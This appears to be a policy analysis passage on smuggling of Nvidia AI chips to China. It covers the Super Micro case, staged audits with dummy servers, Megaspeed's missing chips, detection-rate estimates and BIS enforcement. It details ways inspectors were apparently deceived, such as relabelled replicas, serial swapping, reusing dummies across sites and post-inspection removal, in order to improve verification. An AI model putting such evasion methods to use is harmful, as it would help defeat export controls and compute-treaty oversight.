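Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a firm figure on only part of this, alleging that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that "most" of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore models the amount diverted as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

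Prosecutors give the value of the servers, $510 million, but not the number, which has to be estimated from a price per server. Lui's 27 servers cost $281,000 each, and at that price $510 million would buy about 1,810. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or $250,000 for a server of eight, which gives about 2,040 servers. The main uncertainty is the mix of models. The restricted chips that AsiaOne lists from the indictment are the H100, the H200 and the newer, more expensive B200, and shipments of B200s began that April. If every server had been a B200 machine costing, say, $400,000, there would have been only about 1,275.

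A reasonable estimate is 1,800 to 2,000 servers, holding around 15,000 chips, with 1,300 servers as a cautious lower figure. Over three weeks, that is about 90 servers a day. The whole consignment would have weighed about 250 tonnes before packaging if each server weighed as much as Nvidia's own H100 server. At 90 servers a day, nine days of shipments would have supplied the 804 H100 servers needed to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in six months.

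All the servers passed through one buyer, which allegedly had a few rented warehouses and no use for the machines. The total is too large to call small-lot diversion. The Department of Justice doesn't break that figure down, though, so the servers may have travelled in many small shipments.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes, which dates the written plea agreement to 12 November, reports that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

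The plea settles Sun's part in the conspiracy. It doesn't establish what Liaw knew, and the dollar figures remain the prosecutors' allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Chang lives in Taiwan and hasn't appeared in court. Super Micro isn't a defendant. The company said its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

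Reports of Liaw's trial date conflict, apparently because the court keeps moving it. In July 2026, Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave the date as 2 November. In October, Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reported that the trial would now start in March 2027, because Liaw's lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to the defence. The most recent report, by EconoTimes on 1 December, gives 3 May 2027 as a court date for Liaw. It doesn't specify that this is the trial date, but the trial has most likely been postponed again.

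### Small lots

Much smaller movements appear in trade and procurement records. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 per shipment, which is about the price of one eight-chip server.

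The average could come from a few big shipments and many tiny ones, and smugglers have reasons to declare a false value. Still, these shipments are the closest match in the smuggling evidence to thefts of one server at a time. All 50 together held perhaps 400 chips. If the chips were H100s and a single buyer had collected them, they would have performed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month.

C4ADS also went through Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. That is seven servers' worth, at about $30,000 a chip. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. These purchases show where the chips ended up but not much about where they left the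 legal supply chain, because a university that buys seven servers' worth in China may be buying from someone who smuggled a thousand servers' worth.

The same goes for the sellers in China interviewed in the news reports that Epoch AI summarises. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25, many of whom had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. One vendor in that report described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If 70 sellers each moved three dozen chips a month, they would handle about 30,000 a year, so small sales can add up to a large market. But a shopkeeper with 36 chips could have got them from a traveller's luggage or from a pallet that came through Company-1. Epoch AI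 says it doesn't know how much of the supply comes from each route.

Where prosecutors give the size of a batch within a larger scheme, it is usually a few dozen servers or the equivalent. Lui's order was for 27 servers, and the Houston batches ranged from 23 to 60 baseboards. The Tampa group sent its 400 A100s in two exports, an average of 25 servers' worth each. Professional smugglers therefore seem to have moved goods by the pallet, and one pallet-load can be enough for a covert training run. The 60 baseboards in Hsu's first purchase held 480 H100s, which could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 24 days.

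### How concentrated the known cases are

In April 2026 Epoch AI listed twelve cases of alleged diversion and gave a number of chips for each. The cases total roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, although an A100 counts as only about a third of one.

| Chips in the case | Number of cases | Total chips | H100-equivalents | Share of H100-equivalents |
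|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 (eight servers) | 2 | 66 | 21 | under 0.01% |
| 65 to 1,000 | 1 | 400 | 126 | 0.04% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 7 | about 28,000 | about 28,000 | 10% |
| Over 10,000 | 2 | about 130,000 | about 252,000 | 90% |

The two largest cases are Super Micro, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, at about 111,000. The two smallest involve a college student with six chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. Half the cases had 2,000 chips or fewer, but the average is over 13,000.

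Both of the largest figures are uncertain. The Megaspeed figure counts chips that nobody has accounted for, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China. Without Megaspeed, Super Micro makes up 83% of the remaining chips. If, in addition, only half of Company-1's servers were diverted, Super Micro's share is still about 70%. Newer cases don't change this concentration much either. Lui's servers would add about 8,500 chips if none of them overlap with cases already on the list, and the 74 servers in the Taiwanese indictment would add about 600. So the concentration doesn't depend on any one estimate, and taken at face value it suggests that small lots hardly matter.

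There are good reasons not to take it at face value. A large scheme needs more orders, payments, freight and people, and each gives somebody a chance to notice. A large order can also trigger a check that someone carrying six chips through an airport does not face. One of the brokers on the list, who goes by William, arranged a $120 million order, which was big enough to require a site visit by Nvidia's staff.

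Investigators and reporters also choose what to pursue. Prosecutors and editors with limited time will presumably prefer a $300 million case to one worth $300,000. Once they find a large smuggler, they can trace years of earlier shipments through the accounts and record the whole scheme, while small smugglers are added to the known cases one at a time, if at all. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that "quite a lot of people" smuggle opportunistically, often from a legitimate trading company that has noticed how well chips sell.

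To see how much this could distort the list, suppose that each diverted server has a 0.1% chance of exposing its whole scheme. A scheme of 10,000 servers would almost certainly surface, while one of 250 would have a 22% chance and one of eight a 0.8% chance. For every small case that surfaced, about 1,000 servers would have been diverted in total, whether one at a time or eight at a time.

The two smallest cases on the list would then represent about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, still well below the 130,000 chips in the two largest. But if C4ADS's 50 shipments were 50 separate schemes, found at the same rate, they would represent 50,000 servers, or 400,000 chips, about two and a half times the number of chips on the whole list.

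The higher figure is probably much too high. C4ADS describes a consistent pattern in the shipments, so the same networks may have sent many of them. A systematic search of trade data should also find more than one server in a thousand. But C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mention, so it would have missed every box that the Houston network labelled as adapters.

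## How inspections of missing servers were passed

In a few of the smuggling cases, someone went to check that the servers were where the buyer claimed. These visits are the closest thing in the evidence to an inspection of a supervised site. None of them is publicly known to have stopped a diversion.

### Super Micro's audits of its own customer

Super Micro had good reason to look closely at Company-1, the Southeast Asian firm that allegedly passed its servers on to China. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in revenue. Its orders then grew many times over. Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to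 China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted.

For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff. Prosecutors also accuse him of working with Company-1's executives to manage auditors' access, and of helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

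An honest auditor could have checked the leases without relying on Company-1. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 eventually bought about 10,000 servers, which would need around 100 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. The landlord or the electricity company could have told the auditor whether the leased buildings had close to that much power.

The next audit, in August 2025, was meant to be stricter. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers in Super Micro boxes. Gerut reports that Sun planned for about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals, and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly off site, "enjoying entertainment" that Company-1 had paid for. Sun texted Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw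 replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

The figure of 2,107 therefore comes from one of the accused, since somebody else must have supplied it if the compliance worker was elsewhere. Gerut describes hundreds of dummy servers at this audit, while the Department of Justice refers to thousands over the whole scheme, which is closer to that figure.

At most, the audit established that the warehouses held a large number of boxes with the right labels. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already in China. If every box held a replica, the auditor could have discovered the fraud by plugging in any one of them. At the price Lui paid, 2,107 servers would cost nearly $600 million. Even without opening a box, the auditor could have asked why a company that had supposedly bought them for its own use was keeping them in storage. An unfinished data centre could explain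 that, but the auditor could have visited it to check.

The logistics were elaborate, and Rybicki, an outside commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), called the operation "a pretty sophisticated scheme". The deception itself was fairly crude, because it only had to pass an audit in which nobody switched on the equipment.

Switching on one machine is much less likely to expose small-lot diversion. Eight servers are enough for a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in six months. If someone replaced eight of a site's 1,000 servers with dummies, an inspector who tested one server at random would have a 0.8% chance of picking a dummy. Company-1 was easy to expose because nearly all of its servers were allegedly missing, whereas a careful thief at a supervised site would take only a small share.

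Dummy servers would be easier to detect in a supervised data centre than in a warehouse, because most of a data centre's servers should be running. A dummy in a working rack draws no power and doesn't respond to commands, so an inspector with access to the site's power and network records could notice it without touching it. The rooms where a data centre keeps spare, broken and newly delivered machines would be most like Company-1's warehouses, so inspectors would need to test the servers there too, rather than rely on labels and explanations.

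### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to do a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are still with the buyer named on the paperwork. Prosecutors allege that Sun and a broker prepared by reusing some of the dummies from August. Surveillance cameras filmed the two unboxing dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and packing the dummies back into Super Micro boxes.

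Gerut reports that Sun then met the BIS officer under the name "Michael", claimed to work for Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions. AsiaOne reports that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements during the inspection about servers that had already gone to China.

It isn't clear that the officer believed any of this. The Department of Justice describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the result. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months later, so investigators may already have been suspicious when the officer arrived. The December visit is therefore weaker evidence than the August audit that dummies can fool an inspector, but it shows that the people involved expected them to work on a government official.

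Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct justice. This makes the general story more credible than an untested indictment would, but it doesn't confirm every detail.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use the case to recommend changes to inspections. The company should send its representatives' names and credentials in advance so that the inspector can compare them with whoever turns up, which might have exposed "Michael". Inspectors should also check that the equipment works and look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels. Because people can forge serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them only as a first screen. For stronger proof, the inspector would power up a chip and have it identify itself electronically.

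They also point out that BIS can look up how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many should be in a particular building today. Most buyers don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS. Inspectors under the draft treaty would be better placed because they would have its register, but the register doesn't help if they read the numbers off stickers that the host has just applied.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

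Suspicion of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, rests on a gap between the chips it imported and those Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Nobody has publicly accused it of staging dummy servers. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

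The missing chips, most of which seem to be newer than the H100, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about ten days if they ran at half speed.

Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarized Bloomberg's report. Crypto News Navigator, which carried a similar summary, reports that Nvidia found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia also said that Megaspeed is owned and run entirely outside China and that its cloud services are permitted. None of these statements explains where the other 50,000 chips are.

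Several innocent explanations are possible. Some of the chips may have been in storage or waiting for a data centre to open, and Nvidia may have finished cataloguing before the last imports arrived. The import figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, so a chip that entered Malaysia and then moved to Indonesia could appear twice. No public evidence confirms or rules out any of these explanations.

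Reporters have found other reasons for suspicion. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced Megaspeed's business listings to a near-empty office in Singapore, a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur and a Malaysian data centre. C4ADS uses the company as an example of opaque ownership, which is in tension with Nvidia's assurance about Megaspeed's shareholders. Singapore has confirmed that it is investigating possible export violations, and US agencies are examining whether chips went to China, according to Tom's Hardware. But the condition of a company's registered address is poor evidence of where its 50,000 chips are. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, which can be legal and would explain some of the secrecy.

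Even if every chip turns up, the case shows the limit of a catalogue like Nvidia's, which covers only the chips that were present and cannot reveal any that never reached the site. To find those, an inspector has to start from the import records and ask the company to produce particular chips by serial number. In Company-1's August audit, by contrast, the total was apparently satisfactory, but the items counted were allegedly fake.

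Having several sites also makes a shortfall easier to explain away. A company with ten sites can say that a missing chip is at another one, and inspectors can't disprove this until they have counted the chips at all ten.

### Reports of chips removed after inspection

On 10 December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The report cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said smugglers had sent the chips to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought the parts into China.

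Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that the servers were in place when companies that develop server equipment inspected them, and that the dismantling began after they had passed. The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components* mentions Southeast Asia as one of the regions involved.

This pattern is the most relevant to a supervised site, because the chips were in a data centre and an inspector had seen them. They were removed after the inspection, so even testing every server would only have established where the chips were on that day. An unannounced second visit, a camera under the inspectors' control, or a system in which the chips regularly report their location might have revealed that the hall was empty.

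The evidence for this pattern is thin. Bloomberg and the other outlets were retelling a single report, so they add no independent support. The Information's sources are anonymous, and the coverage doesn't identify the data centres. An unnamed US official later said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. That supports the claim that DeepSeek had the chips, but not the account of how it got them.

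Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners and later rebuilt elsewhere, and had received no tips about them. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* reports that Nvidia added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." This is not a flat denial, and Nvidia's scepticism is weak evidence against the claim because the company would be embarrassed if its inspections had failed.

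An earlier article from the same news site makes the story a little more plausible. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 eight-chip H100 servers for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The order prompted a site visit by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips as diverted and excludes attempts known to have failed, so the visit apparently didn't prevent the diversion. This may be a second case of servers being removed after inspection, or the smugglers may have satisfied Nvidia in some other way.

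A Tom's Hardware article on Megaspeed also says that US authorities have uncovered cases in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. None of the US prosecutions described above includes that allegation.

If The Information's account is right, the smugglers emptied a site rather than diverting small lots. According to Tom's Hardware, they took the data centre apart rack by rack and carried the servers across the border in suitcases. A complete server is far too heavy for a suitcase, so they presumably carried parts. The small loads would have helped at the border, but they wouldn't have hidden anything from an inspector who came back to the data centre.

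The same article reports that the smugglers and their customers preferred eight-chip servers to the 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack because the smaller machines are easier to move covertly. An agreement could make smuggling harder by requiring new chips to come in whole racks. However, if people can take a rack apart as readily as these smugglers allegedly took apart servers, the requirement would only slow a thief down.

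### Counting the same servers twice

Company-1's dummy servers were allegedly used in two inspections, one by Super Micro in August and one by BIS in December. The relabelling suggests that the dummies needed different serial numbers for the second inspection, so anyone who compared the two sets of records might have noticed the same dummies with new numbers. A numbered, tamper-evident seal on each box in August would have made reuse harder, if someone had put the seals on real servers and BIS had known about them.

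There is no indication in the public accounts that anyone moved dummies between warehouses during the August audit. But moving them is an obvious risk when inspectors visit sites in turn, and that risk matters a great deal for the choice between large sites and small ones.

Suppose an operator has diverted 200 servers. If they all came from one large site and inspectors count the whole site at once, the operator needs 200 replacements to pass the count. If two came from each of 100 small sites and inspectors visit one site at a time with enough warning, the operator can pass every count by moving the same two replacements from site to site.

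| Small sites inspected at the same time | Replacements needed to hide 200 missing servers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 |

The replacements could also be real servers borrowed from a site that isn't due for inspection. These would start up normally, so switching them on wouldn't expose the swap. The inspector would have to confirm that each machine was the one registered at that address. A sticker can't prove that, but an electronic identity built into the chip might.

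Surprise inspections also help. Sun would have had difficulty organising a hundred workers and a shuttle bus if the auditors had arrived unannounced. Moving two servers takes much less preparation than staging 2,107, though, so inspectors of small sites would have to give very little warning. The draft treaty's 12-hour target for reaching a site might not be quick enough if the operator learns where the inspectors are heading when they land. The treaty's notice rule for moving chips is more useful because it makes moving a server without declaring it a violation in itself, although someone still has to see the move.

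Unannounced inspections alone wouldn't catch an operator who could afford to keep dummy servers in the racks all the time, and a replica presumably costs a small fraction of the price of a real server. Catching permanent dummies depends on whether inspectors test the machines, while surprise helps mainly against borrowed dummies.

Double counting can happen at a single large site too. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers. If each takes a minute to check, one inspector working eight-hour days needs 26 days to check them all. During that time, the operator could move servers from a counted hall to an uncounted one, where they would be counted again. Inspectors can prevent this by sealing each hall after counting it or by watching the doors between halls. They could do the same at 100 separate addresses, but they would need people or trustworthy cameras at all of them.

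Video could make it affordable to check many sites at once. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which a member of the site's staff carries a camera while a remote auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see inside a particular rack, or have the person hold up a code to prove that the video is live. Twenty auditors could inspect 20 sites at the same time from their desks, which would make it much harder for the sites to share servers. But the auditors would have to rely on the host's staff, which is what went wrong in the August audit. Avellar and Grunewald rate video checks as less effective than in-person visits, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time.

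How much dispersal helps with double counting depends on who controls the sites. A technician who steals from one small data centre can't easily borrow a server from another company's building to cover the gap. An operator with 100 sites can borrow from any of them, and a host state can make rival operators lend to each other. Dispersal therefore most helps operators with many sites and governments, which inspectors have most reason to distrust.

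## How much chip smuggling is detected, and how late

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Of that central estimate, nearly 300,000 comes from public allegations. The rest is an allowance for undiscovered smuggling, and it depends heavily on one assumed number.

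### From alleged chips to an estimated total

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One counts chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, and the other counts chips resold inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from the twelve alleged cases, which total 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts that total by treating the allegations as about 80% accurate overall, with a range of 61% to 94%. It also counts between half and all of Super Micro's servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then divides the result by a detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has become publicly known, which has a median of about 25%.

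Epoch AI's diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the 1.13 million that comes from dividing the alleged 282,000 by a 25% detection rate. Discounts to the alleged total explain most of the difference. Taking the middle of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed leaves about 190,000, and removing another fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000, which implies a total of around 610,000 at the same detection rate. Epoch AI's figure needn't match this midpoint calculation, because it comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs. At a 25% detection rate, the median of 530,000 corresponds to about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents having really reached China.

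For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 a year for April to July 2025, when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for legal export to China. The Financial Times had reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through sellers a reporter could find, and scales the total up to include them. The resulting estimate is 700,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

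The published figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on diversion. The lower end of its interval is 290,000, which is higher than the lower end for either diversion (180,000) or resale (230,000). This happens because a very low draw from one model is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other.

That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two models are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Five of the twelve diversion cases also serve as resale evidence, and much of the information behind both models comes from the same few newspapers. If the reporters overestimated the trade, both estimates would be too high, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error. The published interval is probably too narrow.

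### The assumed detection rate

Epoch AI's 25% figure is an assumption based partly on detection rates for other hidden offences, which it cites as 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than the drug trade because chip smuggling involves financial fraud and catching one offender can reveal years of earlier deals.

The comparison is reasonable but loose. A tax authority already knows who its taxpayers are and can audit any of them, while BIS may never have heard of a shell company in Malaysia. Epoch AI also doesn't specify whether the rates it borrows count offenders or money, and the two can differ widely when a few offenders are much larger than the rest.

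The main text gives the 90% range for the rate as 10–80%, but a note gives it as 10–60%. The difference is less important because the medians are nearly the same.

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China | Total if about 130,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 520,000 |
| 33% | 850,000 | 390,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 220,000 |
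| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

With 130,000 as the starting point, raising the upper limit on the detection rate from 60% to 80% lowers the smallest plausible total by about 50,000. Reducing the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds nearly 800,000 to the total. The important uncertainty is therefore how low the detection rate could be, and neither version of the range goes below 10%.

The resale model is a partial check on the 25% detection rate because it doesn't use that rate. If 700,000 H100-equivalents reached China and about 130,000 of them are publicly known, the detection rate is 19%. Across the model's full interval, the rate ranges from 6% to 57%. The evidence from sellers is therefore compatible with 25%, but equally compatible with half that.

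### How independent the earlier estimates are

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Center for a New American Security, 2025). In 2023, they had put even odds on the 2024 total exceeding 12,500.

Epoch AI took its method for estimating resales from Grunewald and Fist, who started from the roughly 70 sellers in the Wall Street Journal's report and allowed for half or double that number. The sales per seller are much less certain. Their own tally of news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, which they used as the bottom of their range. They set the top at 12,000 because some reports described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips.

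The result depends heavily on this choice. If 75 sellers each sold 200 chips a year, the total would be only 15,000. At about 1,600 chips each, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, it would be nearly 120,000. Most of the estimated volume therefore rests on a judgement about how often the very large deals happen.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. At those averages, all 132 listings would total roughly 100,000 chips in December 2024. That fits their estimate, but they call the data patchy and expect some listings were fake.

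They also considered a route in which cloud companies act as fronts and each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, but they put the chance that it was in use in 2024 at only about 20%. The later allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed closely resemble this route. If the allegations are true, the 2024 estimate gave too little weight to very large buyers.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. It adds the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each chip as one H100, to 312,000 for 2025 from ChinaTalk's own simulation. The simulation had given 240,000 for 2025 before the Super Micro indictment, so that one case raised the figure by 30%. The estimate therefore probably depends as much on how much smuggling investigators have found as on how much took place.

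Epoch AI's comparison puts the three sets of figures in the same units:

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close. Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers moved more of the newer models.

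These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also adjusted for the Super Micro indictment and the same Financial Times report. Only Epoch AI's diversion model doesn't depend on a guess about how much each seller moves, but it depends on a guess about the detection rate.

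### How the known cases came to light

Prosecutors seldom reveal what started an investigation, so an informant may have prompted some of the cases below. For each case, the table shows the earliest check or exposure in the public accounts and how long after the scheme's first known act it came.

| Case | What exposed it | Time before exposure or charges | Stopped before reaching China |
|---|---|---|---|
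| Zheng, Kelly and English | Seller's compliance review | 9 months until the first sale lapsed; 34 until charges | Both orders, 1,250 servers in total |
| Houston | BIS detained a shipment | 4 months until the detention; 12 until the guilty plea | At least 32 baseboards (up to 256 chips) |
| Tampa | Law enforcement investigation | 13 months until charges | 50 H200s and ten H100 machines |
| Super Micro | Company holds and audits, a BIS inspection, then charges | About 29 months until charges | None reported |
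| Lui | Federal investigation | At least 33 months until the indictment | None reported |
| Taiwanese indictment | Prosecutors' investigation | Start of the scheme unclear | At most 56 servers |
| Megaspeed | Journalists using customs records | Two to three years | None reported |
| $103 million shipment to mainland China | Journalists talking to a trader | About four months | None reported |
| 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | C4ADS, using trade records | From eight months to over three years | None reported |

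Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, had been investigating since spring 2026 when they detained the Nvidia manager on 28 July, according to ServerNews' *На Тайване задержали сотрудника NVIDIA в ходе расследования контрабанды ИИ-чипов в Китай* (2026). The investigation began with Super Micro and its distributors and later reached Nvidia. Of the 130 servers in the indictment, 74 allegedly entered China, so the authorities can have seized at most 56 (43%) before the servers got there.

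The Tampa case has the best-documented seizures. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that the government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. If the ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines held eight H100s each, law enforcement stopped 130 chips, including the 50 H200s. The 400 A100s that got through had about as much computing power as 126 H100s, so law enforcement stopped about half of the computing power the group tried to export.

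Such success is unusual. The seizures in the table total about 830 chips, assuming every server and baseboard held eight and Taiwanese authorities seized all 56 servers. Authorities have probably seized more than the public accounts show, but even ten times the 830 would be only about 5% of the chips in Epoch AI's twelve cases.

Refused sales stopped far more chips. English's two orders included 1,100 servers with up to 8,800 restricted chips. But a refused buyer still has the money and can try another seller, as English did two months after the first sale lapsed.

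Journalists found about half of the twelve cases on Epoch AI's list, including Megaspeed, and those cases account for over 40% of the alleged computing power. Journalists can find these cases partly because selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so sellers advertise and some are willing to talk. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips. In written testimony to the US House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen credits The Information with finding eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, each with evidence of deals worth over $100 million. Grunewald and Fist describe the same reporting more cautiously, as interviews with eight smugglers that documented several large deals.

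A press report counts as detection in Epoch AI's model even if no government acts on it. Allen also cites a December 2024 article in The Information that described smugglers copying the serial numbers of Super Micro servers to get through inspections. The article appeared eight months before the August 2025 audit of Company-1 and 15 months before prosecutors charged anyone in the Super Micro case.

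Delays like these would defeat an agreement that limits training. The servers that allegedly went to China over three weeks in spring 2025 held around 15,000 chips. Even if all were H100s, they could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 11 weeks at half their peak speed. Prosecutors filed the indictment ten months after the last of those shipments.

### The agency doing the looking

BIS has had very few people to look for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia in 2025, with one covering all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The agency's 2024 enforcement budget of about $55 million had to cover all controlled exports, including those to Russia. By comparison, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three deals that journalists had reported. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese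 governments also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

There are also many sellers. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on Grunewald's article *How banned AI chips end up in China*, describe a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. An officer can monitor the distributors but has little hope of tracking every reseller's customers.

BIS's total budget was $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025, and Gerut reports that Congress has since approved another $44 million, with provisions for new officers in Taiwan and Finland. For the 2027 financial year, the Trump administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls. The bill summarised in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.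 Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would give BIS less than it needs, partly because its technology is outdated.

*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training for exporters has slowed as fines rise. This shift could do more harm than good, because sellers' compliance staff need to know what to look for, and in the Zheng case a seller's staff stopped more chips than all the seizures in the table combined. However, the threat of a large fine gives a company a reason to employ such staff.

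Penalties are a bad measure of how much chip smuggling BIS finds. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the year to May 2026 for semiconductor technology that went illegally to China. But $347 million of that came from two cases that didn't involve diverted AI chips: a $252 million fine on Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, and $95 million from Cadence Design Systems over chip design technology.

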